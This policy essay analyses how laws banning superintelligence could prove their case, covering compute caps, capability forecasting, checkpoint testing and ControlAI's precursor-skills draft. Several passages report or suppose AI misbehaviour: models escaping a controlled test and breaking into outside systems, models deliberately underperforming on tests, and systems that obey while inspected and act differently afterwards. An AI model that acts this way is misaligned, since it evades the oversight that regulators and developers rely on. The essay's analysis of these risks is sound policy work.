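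This arrangement avoids much of the statistical difficulty. A count of operations is enough to place a model in the category, so the Commission doesn't need a test. A provider whose benchmark results are ambiguous will probably fail to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must then apply a list of criteria, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

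A provider can't easily tell what evidence would succeed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary" and says the Commission keeps broad freedom to interpret them. The comparison with "the most advanced models" also changes as those models improve.

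If the presumption is mistaken, a European provider must still carry out some risk assessments, security measures and paperwork, but the model stays on the market. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a mistake could lead to the destruction of the system. The same presumption would need much better justification in that bill, because many models trained with more than 10^25 operations may be well below any plausible definition of superintelligence.

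### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

AI companies have sometimes put the burden of proof on themselves. Anthropic's policy required stricter protections for models that reached a certain level of ability with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached that level. But unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out, so it applied the protections.

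Reuters reported a similar decision by OpenAI in August 2026. The company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls.

In the 100-task example, this approach treats every score of 52 or more as over the limit. It will often be wrong about models near the limit, but the mistake does fairly little harm if it leads only to more security and a delay. A company also doesn't have to wait for proof of danger, which might come only after someone has misused the model.

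These decisions are weaker evidence of how companies would behave under a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own policies, judged their own tests and could still release their models. If a company had to destroy any model whose danger it could not rule out, it would have a strong reason to decide that it had ruled the danger out. An outside inspector would have to make the judgement, and the law would have to set the highest acceptable chance of danger.

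### How would the British bill prove its case?

A bill before the British Parliament would make a series of presumptions about the development of superintelligence and set a maximum sentence of life in prison. ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of the two houses had asked Burnham to support the bill and that the government called it the wrong approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November 2026 as the date of the next stage, the second reading, and describes the bill as unlikely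 to go much further.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't compare AI with human performance. No one could safely test directly whether an AI meets it, so the draft relies on four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction.

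A developer can commit the main offence intentionally or recklessly. To prove recklessness, the prosecution must show a substantial risk that the developer's work could lead to superintelligence, and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have behaved differently. The draft presumes that this risk exists if the work is materially connected with a "material improvement" in one of the four skills. An improvement is material if a relevant expert, given the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it a meaningful increase.

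The government could set test thresholds as evidence of a material improvement, "but not conclusive evidence". A developer could then argue that a high score came from leaked questions, and a prosecutor could argue that a model had improved even though it scored below the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat imperfect tests, but it leaves a developer who stays below every published threshold unsure of being safe from prosecution.

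Under another clause, if a developer ignored precautions prescribed by the government, and this was materially connected with the risk, the court could treat that as enough to show reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". This seems to mean that the developer would only have to produce some evidence to the contrary, not persuade the court, and the prosecution would then have to prove its case. The clause that presumes a substantial risk doesn't specify what a defendant would have to do to overcome that presumption.

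Intentional development may be easier to prove than recklessness. Under the draft, activities designed to help develop superintelligence include those designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A company that deliberately trained a model to be better at independent hacking could apparently commit the offence even if the model was far from able to overcome a government. The prosecution would have to prove what the company was trying to improve, which its documents might show, but would not have to prove that superintelligence existed or was close.

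The draft solves a difficult problem of proof by forbidding something easier to detect, but the ban also covers work that may have little to do with superintelligence. For example, a security company might train a model to attack networks in order to find weaknesses before criminals do, and the draft doesn't allow the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

Inspectors could test a system without letting the developer watch or record the test. That would keep the questions secret, but a developer on trial would find it harder to challenge the result.

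### Different proof for different consequences

ControlAI's draft requires different levels of certainty for different decisions. A minister who "reasonably believes" that a developer has broken or is likely to break the law could suspend work that creates a material risk. The minister could also issue an emergency direction to stop work, even if nobody had broken the law, if they reasonably believed that a precursor skill was reaching a dangerous level and that the direction was necessary. The direction would last up to six months and could be renewed only after a review and a statement to Parliament.

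A law with a human-performance ceiling could separate the consequences more completely. It might require a developer to get a licence to continue developing or selling a system, and reserve prison for people who lied to inspectors or knowingly continued without a licence.

| Decision | Who has the burden | What that side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | developer | the system is not above the limit, with at most a 5% risk of error |
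| Short suspension | regulator | reasonable grounds to suspect that it is above the limit |
| Fine | regulator | the company more likely than not broke a licensing rule |
| Prison | prosecutor | beyond reasonable doubt, the person lied or knowingly defied an order |

In the original example, a system that scored 60 out of 100 would not get a licence, but the score would not make anyone a criminal. A jury would have to decide whether someone received an order and ignored it, which is the kind of fact juries are used to judging. It would not have to decide whether the system's true success rate was above 60%.

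Putting the burden of proof on developers at the licensing stage also gives them a reason to pay for better tests. The developer of the 50% system has a 38% chance of failing a test with 100 tasks, but almost no chance of failing one with 1,000. If the regulator had the burden, the developer of an illegal system would benefit from a small, noisy test and might object to every attempt to enlarge it.

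The developer should not be able to keep retesting a system until it gets a lucky result. A system with a true success rate of exactly 60% has about a 4% chance of scoring 51 or less on a fresh set of 100 tasks. After 17 sets, it is more likely than not to have done so at least once. The regulator would have to combine all the results or fix the number of attempts in advance.

A mistaken licence refusal can ruin a company, even if the refusal is classed as an administrative decision. The company would therefore need reasons, access to the evidence and an independent retest within a fixed time. Small developers might be unable to afford a 1,000-task test with a good human baseline, and the burden of proof would then favour large companies even if their systems were no safer. Public funding for the tests would reduce this problem.

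If a system can escape human control during training, prosecuting people only for defying an order may come too late, because the developer may never have the chance to obey. The law could instead make it a crime to start a large training run without a licence, but the regulator would then have to decide whether to grant one before there was a system to test.

A score is a lower bound on what a system can do, so a developer that met the 5% standard would have shown only that its system was below the limit when tested with the inspectors' methods. Under the European guidelines, a provider whose arguments the Commission has accepted must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A licence under a ceiling could include the same duty, so that the appearance of a better scaffold would trigger a retest, with the burden of proof still on the developer.

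## Can anyone tell before training that a model will cross the limit?

The Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's draft both forbid developing superintelligence, so they have to take effect before a forbidden system exists. But a system has to exist before anyone can test its abilities, and by the time an inspector finds a finished model above the limit, someone has already broken the law. To comply, a developer has to forecast how capable a model will be before training it, or at least notice during training that it is getting close to the limit.

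### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

For most of its training, a language model practises guessing the next token in a text. Its loss measures how bad the guesses are, and is low when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing, and formulas called scaling laws describe how fast. A common form is

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

Here C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Engineers estimate E, A and α by training a few small models. Suppose E is 1.7, and the part of the loss above 1.7 shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. If a model trained with 10^20 operations has a loss of 2.7, one trained with 10^24 should have a loss of about 2.1. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) calls scaling laws of this kind well established.

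A legislature can't do much with a loss of 2.1, because it doesn't show whether a model can draft a contract or break into a bank. A ceiling requires forecasts of test scores, but on some tests small models score close to zero while larger ones suddenly do well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that such jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. As the model improves steadily at the steps, its score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

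*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes that scoring is the whole explanation. If it were, a regulator could forecast the steps instead. The paper re-marked two exam benchmarks with measures that give partial credit, and the scores still began to improve only when the training loss had fallen below a certain level. Because loss is predictable, knowing that level in advance would give a useful warning. But researchers find it by watching models pass it, which is too late if the law forbids the ability.

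Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the same two answers 6% and 8%. It gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did.

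The effect was large on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. The model's log-probability for the right answer closely tracked compute on about 90% of the questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the right answer with the wrong options, the resulting score closely tracked compute on only about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

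Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences. A developer and a regulator could therefore both forecast honestly and still disagree about whether a planned model would be legal.

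### Forecasts from smaller models

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecast, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. However, that network uses a model's scores from earlier in its training, so it can help developers decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

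The hardest case is a test on which every small model fails, because a row of zeros has no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the small models help. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, measure how the score rises as they reveal more, and fit one curve to everything. Leaving out terms for a minimum and maximum score, the curve is

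score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aC + bH + c)))

where C is now the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c come from the small models' results. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test. If revealing another fifth of the solution helps as much as ten times the compute, then a small model that sees three-fifths of it can stand in for an unaided model trained with 1,000 times as much.

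In one experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues used small models, trained with at most 10^20 operations, to forecast how a model trained with 10^23 would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A stronger model that had seen the solution helped the small models choose each token. The forecast was within three points of the actual score, 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the models and tests in the study, this help reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

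Ordinary forecasts can also be far too high. In one case, a curve fitted to two small models predicted that a larger one would score almost 100% on a mathematics contest, but the larger model scored 12%. A ban based on that forecast would have stopped a harmless project.

The method requires a verified solution to every problem, and nobody can write one for a task beyond human ability. van Adrichem and colleagues did not test it on agents, and the model in their GSM8K forecast was trained with a thousandth of the compute at which S. 2938's testing duties begin. The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on how many small models a developer trains. The GSM8K forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points with several runs at most model sizes, but by 10.2 points with only the original runs, mostly one at each size.

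Such a forecast also assumes that the large model will use the same training method and test set-up as the small ones, so it can't predict any gains from a better scaffold added later or from a new model design. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress in a single step.

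### How well have forecasters done?

An agency could instead ask a panel of experts when AI will reach the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from late 2025 about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute published the results.

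The experts were too cautious, apparently by five years, but the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted on the institute's page. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A difference of three problems is weak evidence about how much AI had improved.

Other forecasts by such panels have also been low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants in a 2022 tournament gave to results AI later achieved on three benchmarks. Experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In spring 2026, the institute asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answers were 3 to 3.5 hours, and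 METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

The best record of AI forecasts is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compares the median forecasts of 421 people for the end of 2025 with the results. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030.

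| Test | Median forecast | Best score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points higher |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points lower |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points higher |
| Cybench (attacking computer systems) | 62% | 82% | 20 points higher |

These are good forecasts by the standards of the field. But if a law had set the limit at 70% on Cybench, officials who relied on this panel would have expected AI to end the year eight points below the limit, and it ended 12 points above. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did.

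A panel predicts how capable the best model anyone builds will be, not the result of a particular training run. The developer knows how much compute and what data it plans to use, so it should be able to predict that result more accurately. But under a ban, it would have a reason to forecast low. A regulator could reduce that problem by publishing each developer's forecasts beside the results and requiring a wider margin below the limit from developers that repeatedly forecast too low.

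### Testing while the model trains

Since forecasts can fail, a regulator would also want to test the model as it develops. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and an inspector could test each one. The law would then need a working limit below the legal one, because the model keeps improving until the next test:

working limit = legal limit ÷ 2^(t/d)

Ability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests, where t is the time between tests and d is the time ability takes to double. If time horizons double every four months, which is within the range of METR's estimates, they can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in the six months between tests. To enforce a ten-hour limit, the regulator would have to stop a model at about three and a half hours.

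| Time between tests | Working limit, four-month doubling | Working limit, three-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 3 months | 5.9 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 12 months | 1 hour 15 minutes | 38 minutes |

But the table is too reassuring, because doubling times describe a series of finished models from many developers. A single model starts its training with no abilities and may match the best existing systems a few months later. Scheduling tests by compute would be safer than scheduling them by the calendar, but the steps between tests would have to be small. In the series of models that van Adrichem and colleagues used for GSM8K, every model trained with less than 10^22 operations scored 2% or lower, and the one trained with 10^23 scored 25.9%. If the limit had been 10%, an inspector who tested only after each tenfold increase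 in compute could have found no cause for concern in one test and a model far above the limit in the next.

Hints could give earlier warning here too. Among weak models with almost equal scores, one attempt per problem with hints ranked the models about as accurately as five or six attempts without hints. An inspector could therefore use fewer attempts to see whether a checkpoint that still fails the test is getting closer to passing.

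Frequent tests of agents are more expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so ten attempts at each of 20 checkpoints would cost up to $1 million. Pausing training during a test could cost far more. If a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a two-week pause costs about $67 million. If training continues during the test, the model may have crossed the limit by the time the inspector has the results.

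A checkpoint can also look weaker than the finished model, because developers teach many skills in a later stage of training. The inspector would have to give each checkpoint a short version of that later training before testing it.

### What did the developer know?

A developer that crosses the limit unexpectedly may have been unlucky or reckless. ControlAI's draft would require a court to consider how foreseeable the risk was, given the information the developer had, and whether the developer ignored "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". Extra precautions could count in the developer's favour, but not if they were meant to manage the dangers of superintelligence rather than prevent its development.

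Forecasts would be obvious evidence in such a case. Suppose the limit is 50% on some test and a developer predicts that its model will score 48%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 4.3 points, as achieved with hints, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 38%. A court might well call that a substantial risk. To reduce the chance to 5%, the developer would have to aim for a score of about 39.5%.

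Testing checkpoints during training would strengthen the evidence. If the developer expected a score of 20% halfway through and measured 35%, a careful engineer would stop and recalculate, and a developer that carried on could hardly claim to be surprised by the final result. But it would be hard to blame anyone for a sudden jump after a series of low scores, because Lourie and colleagues found many tasks to be unpredictable.

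This could encourage companies not to forecast at all, so that their files contain no warnings. The draft's comparison with a reasonable person offers some protection, because a reasonable developer that could afford a very large training run would train some small models first. A clearer rule would require every developer to file a forecast before a large run, with its method and past errors, and to report any checkpoint that exceeded the forecast by more than a stated amount.

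### Stopping well short

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draw a more drastic conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, governments should set conservative limits and stop well before anyone trains a system that has them. Their draft agreement would cap training at slightly less compute than many near-frontier models had used by 2025.

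They also think a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Governments would then have to supervise how people run it as well as how they train new models, which would require more invasive monitoring. A developer could use the model internally to speed up its AI research, so a test shortly before public release might come too late.

The possible harm may justify a wide margin, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. The better forecasts of the past year suggest that developers can predict some of a model's abilities before training, but those forecasts mostly concern exam questions. Nobody has shown that the same methods can predict when a model will become able to evade human control.

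The main objection to a wide margin is that it forbids much harmless work. With tests every six months, a ten-hour limit becomes a working limit of three and a half hours, which would have ruled out Claude Opus 4.5. If the regulator also allows for tests that understate a model's horizon by half, the working limit falls to about 1 hour 46 minutes, roughly the level of OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025.

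Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would reduce the loss by letting people keep using current AI and by exempting safe systems built for one application, such as self-driving cars. These measures would help a carmaker more than a hospital that wanted a better general assistant.

A regulator could also allow a narrower margin in exchange for closer inspection. By the four-month figures above, a developer that accepted monthly tests could continue to 8.4 hours instead of 3.5. More frequent tests would not help much if a new training method produced a large jump between two tests. MIRI's proposal deals with that danger by restricting research into such methods, a step that Scher and colleagues themselves call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

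## Do other kinds of limit avoid these problems?

A legislature could avoid comparing AI with people by limiting something else, such as the computing used to train a system, the harm the system could do, or its skill at a few dangerous tasks. It could also let experts weigh several kinds of evidence.

### Counting operations

MIRI's draft agreement limits training compute.

| Operations in a training run | Rule in the draft |
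|---|---|
| up to 10^22 | no approval or monitoring |
| above 10^22 | approval in advance, then monitoring |
| above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | forbidden |
| above 10^24 | forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They call compute "an available proxy". An inspector who counts operations doesn't need a list of tasks or a human baseline, and doesn't have to get a model to show its full ability. The developer can estimate the count before a run starts, so it knows whether the run is legal.

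Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. One of their examples is a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect, because kilotons measure the strength of an explosion. A limit on training compute, counted in operations, restricts what goes into a model, so it is more like a limit on the amount of uranium in a bomb.

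The agreement also bans superintelligence itself, which it defines as AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors wouldn't have to test for that, because the agreement presumes that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorization aims to create superintelligence. A parallel version on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same rule. The presumption would apply even to a company that secretly used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather. The company could have asked for one of the draft's exemptions first, but unlike the European rules, the clause doesn't give a developer a way to rebut the presumption afterwards.

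Counting operations is easy only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft would therefore require owners to use a monitored facility for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 such chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone who wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would have to wait a long time or use a much larger cluster, which is harder to hide. But governments would have to find the world's large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse such controls, but they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

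### How fast does a compute limit go out of date?

Compute is only a rough measure of ability, because better algorithms and data let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations three years from now would match one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 today. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025.

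A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold ability constant, at a pace that depends on the rate of improvement. That rate could be well above or below the estimate. Epoch AI's rough figure of a five- to tenfold yearly fall in the cost of a given ability is higher, but it measures the price of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Cap after two years, starting from 10^24 | Time until the cap reaches 10^22 |
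|---|---|---|
| twofold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
| threefold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| fivefold | 4 × 10^22 | 2.9 years |
| tenfold | 10^22 | 2 years |

Once the cap reaches 10^22, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could exceed it in about a week. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, which is one reason they want to restrict research into better training methods.

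Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a cap of 10^24 operations, the same figure MIRI proposed two years later. If left unchanged, Miotti's cap would have been about nine times too high by then, after two years of threefold annual improvement. The two limits also use different units, because Miotti counted calculations with 32-bit numbers and MIRI's draft converts operations to a 16-bit standard. Miotti called his thresholds "imperfect proxies" and wanted governments to review them at least once a year. His treaty separately banned human-level AI and AI that exceeds people in "most or all domains", so it would have needed a comparison with humans as well.

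MIRI's draft makes a technical body responsible for updating the thresholds. The body's head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body could test new models to decide where the thresholds should be. Those tests would have the weaknesses of any other benchmark, and a faulty one might lead the body to set the cap too high or too low, but a developer who had stayed under the published cap would still be in compliance.

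The cap would still forbid a lot of harmless training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and was far from superintelligent. The cap also wouldn't limit the test-time compute people use to get more out of existing models.

### Limiting what a system could do to the state

Miotti's organization, ControlAI, has since drafted a British bill that would make suppliers of AI computing keep records of their customers, but doesn't cap the operations in a training run. ControlAI instead defines the banned system as one that can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading authorities such as the army and the police.

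The bill's supporters think this definition describes the danger itself. Introducing the bill in Parliament, Alex Sobel said that a superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons. In an article for PoliticsHome, he argues that the government must treat the threat as a national security priority and that delaying international talks makes it worse. The definition would allow an AI that outperformed every mathematician and lawyer, as long as it couldn't threaten the state. It also doesn't depend on whether programming counts as one task or five thousand.

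Since a direct test would be too dangerous, inspectors could use a simulation, as AISI does with its mock company networks. But the network in The Last Ones has no defenders, and a realistic test would need people to respond to the attack as the intelligence services would. Even then, a failed attack in the simulation wouldn't prove that a real one would fail.

Real incidents provide some evidence, but only after the fact. Mondaq (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organizations, apparently because a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. These events show that AI can get past some companies' defences. A prosecutor would still have to show that the same system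 could overcome or evade the British authorities and do "serious damage", which the draft doesn't define.

Whether an AI system is legal could also change without any change to the system. Suppose a system can disable the computers that several police forces use to dispatch officers. If the police replace those computers with more secure ones, the system may become legal. If a government neglected its defences, more systems would become illegal.

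A system can meet the definition without being generally intelligent. The draft counts anything as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify. A computer virus that learned to evade the army's security software might therefore qualify as a superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. That definition may suit a minister worried about cyberattacks, but it is quite different from what Bostrom meant by "superintelligence".

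Other definitions based on effects set the bar higher. MIRI's requires the ability to destroy humanity. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, describes AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Proving all three before a disaster would be very difficult. Such a definition is easier to use for an emergency power than for a crime, because a minister can act on an attack that is already under way.

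The government has rejected both ideas. The Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq, and that blocking access wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are leaving room for narrower measures against national security risks. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan had said in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that its possible development must be taken seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

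### Limiting a short list of skills

The four "precursor skills" in ControlAI's draft are much easier to test than the power to defeat a government. The table adds a test an inspector might use for each skill.

| Skill | What the draft counts | Possible test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking computer systems | gaining unauthorized access | attacking a simulated network | how real defenders respond |
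| Manipulating people | getting them to do something seriously harmful | persuading volunteers to do something harmless | whether people would agree to real harm |
| Acquiring money | obtaining enough to pay for infrastructure, services or staff | running a small business | whether success continues on a larger scale |
| Developing dangerous technology | designing, making or obtaining weapons, for example | designing a harmless substitute | whether the system could produce a real weapon |

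Testing four skills is much easier than testing most of human cognition, and a system could be illegal because of its hacking ability even if it lacked unrelated skills such as map reading. For each skill, though, the inspector still has to choose a scaffold and a computing budget, and consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

Existing tests may also measure the wrong thing. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in people's opinions about British policy. The draft's definition of manipulation covers only harmful acts and excludes opinions and other protected speech. Researchers can't ethically persuade volunteers to commit such acts, so an inspector would have to infer the forbidden skill from a related one.

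The draft counts only what a system can do without meaningful human direction, so it doesn't cover a model that helps an expert design a biological weapon if the expert directs every important step. This makes sense in a bill about AI escaping human control, but it leaves out a danger that many people worry about more.

The draft restricts a "material improvement" in a skill instead of setting a maximum level, but it doesn't give a starting point for measuring the improvement. If the starting point is an untrained model, which can do nothing, almost any hacking ability is an increase. If it is the developer's last model, small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them being material.

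A list can also leave out a skill that turns out to matter. Sobel warned Parliament about AI that replicates itself and resists attempts to shut it down, but the list names neither ability. The government could add them by regulation if Parliament agreed, but it would have to know about a dangerous skill before adding it, and a new one might appear in a system before anyone thought to test for it.

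ControlAI tries to reduce this gap by requiring developers to manage other abilities that could carry over to the listed skills. Programming is one example, because a model that is better at finding ordinary software faults will probably be better at finding security flaws. Reasoning and planning could help with all four skills. If regulators interpreted the requirement broadly, they would be limiting general ability again and would have to decide how much to allow.

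The draft treats automated AI research differently from the other dangers by banning intentional work on it. This is research in which AI systems carry out a substantial part of the work without a person specifying or approving their objectives, designs or methods before each important stage. Inspectors could check compliance by reading a laboratory's records instead of scoring its models. For the four skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count, but the rule on research has no such exclusion, so a laboratory might be able to comply by having an employee approve every plan without reading it.

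OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also set thresholds for particular abilities, such as hacking, but crossing one leads to stronger protections, not a ban.

### Weighing several signs

Since each of these measures can fail, an expert panel could consider several together, such as a system's training compute, its results on hacking tests and its record of evading controls. Suppose each measure flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones, independently of the others.

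| The panel stops a system that shows | Dangerous systems stopped | Harmless systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| any of the signs | 99% | 27% |
| at least two | 90% | 3% |
| all three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two signs works better here than relying on one, because it catches more dangerous systems and stops fewer harmless ones. But the signs may not be independent. A model that deliberately underperforms could look safe on the hacking tests and behave well while being watched, so that its training compute is the only sign of danger. A panel using its judgement might act on one very alarming result, which the two-sign rule would forbid.

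Regulators couldn't examine every new model this closely, so they might use compute to decide which ones to test. Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Testing all 1,000 would catch about four dangerous models and produce about 50 false alarms. If a compute trigger selects 50 models, including four of the dangerous ones, testing those would catch about three and produce two or three false alarms. Regulators would run 950 fewer tests, but they wouldn't test the fifth dangerous model, perhaps because its developer had found a way to train it with less compute.

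MIRI's draft combines a trigger of this kind with its fixed cap. Before a run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer would have to hand over its code, estimate the compute, and give inspectors access to its training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and would check that it used only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could then examine checkpoints and pause the run if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

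A developer can't know in advance what will worry officials, and might lose months of work if officials stop a run halfway. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to be able to decide quickly, but they also let either country's inspectors refuse approval. A Chinese inspector could block an American company's run, or the reverse, for commercial or military reasons that have little to do with safety. Nobody would have that power under a fixed cap alone, but a developer could then plan a run at 99% of the cap and continue even if the model showed alarming abilities.

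The same conflict arises in the British draft, which tries to limit ministers' discretion. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the government would have to publish a statement to Parliament explaining the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them and why the precautions went no further than necessary. It would have to review that statement at least every six months. A minister issuing an emergency direction to stop work would have to include the evidence for it and consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. A developer would therefore have something specific to challenge, but it still wouldn't know beforehand exactly when a minister would act.

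Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed international principles that don't set a ceiling on ability. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four. Two of them are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Under such a rule, a system could be better than people at everything as long as they could still control it. Inspectors could test this by interrupting the system, taking away its access to tools and shutting it down. But a system that obeyed during the inspection might behave differently afterwards, and the more capable it was, the harder it would be for inspectors to tell.
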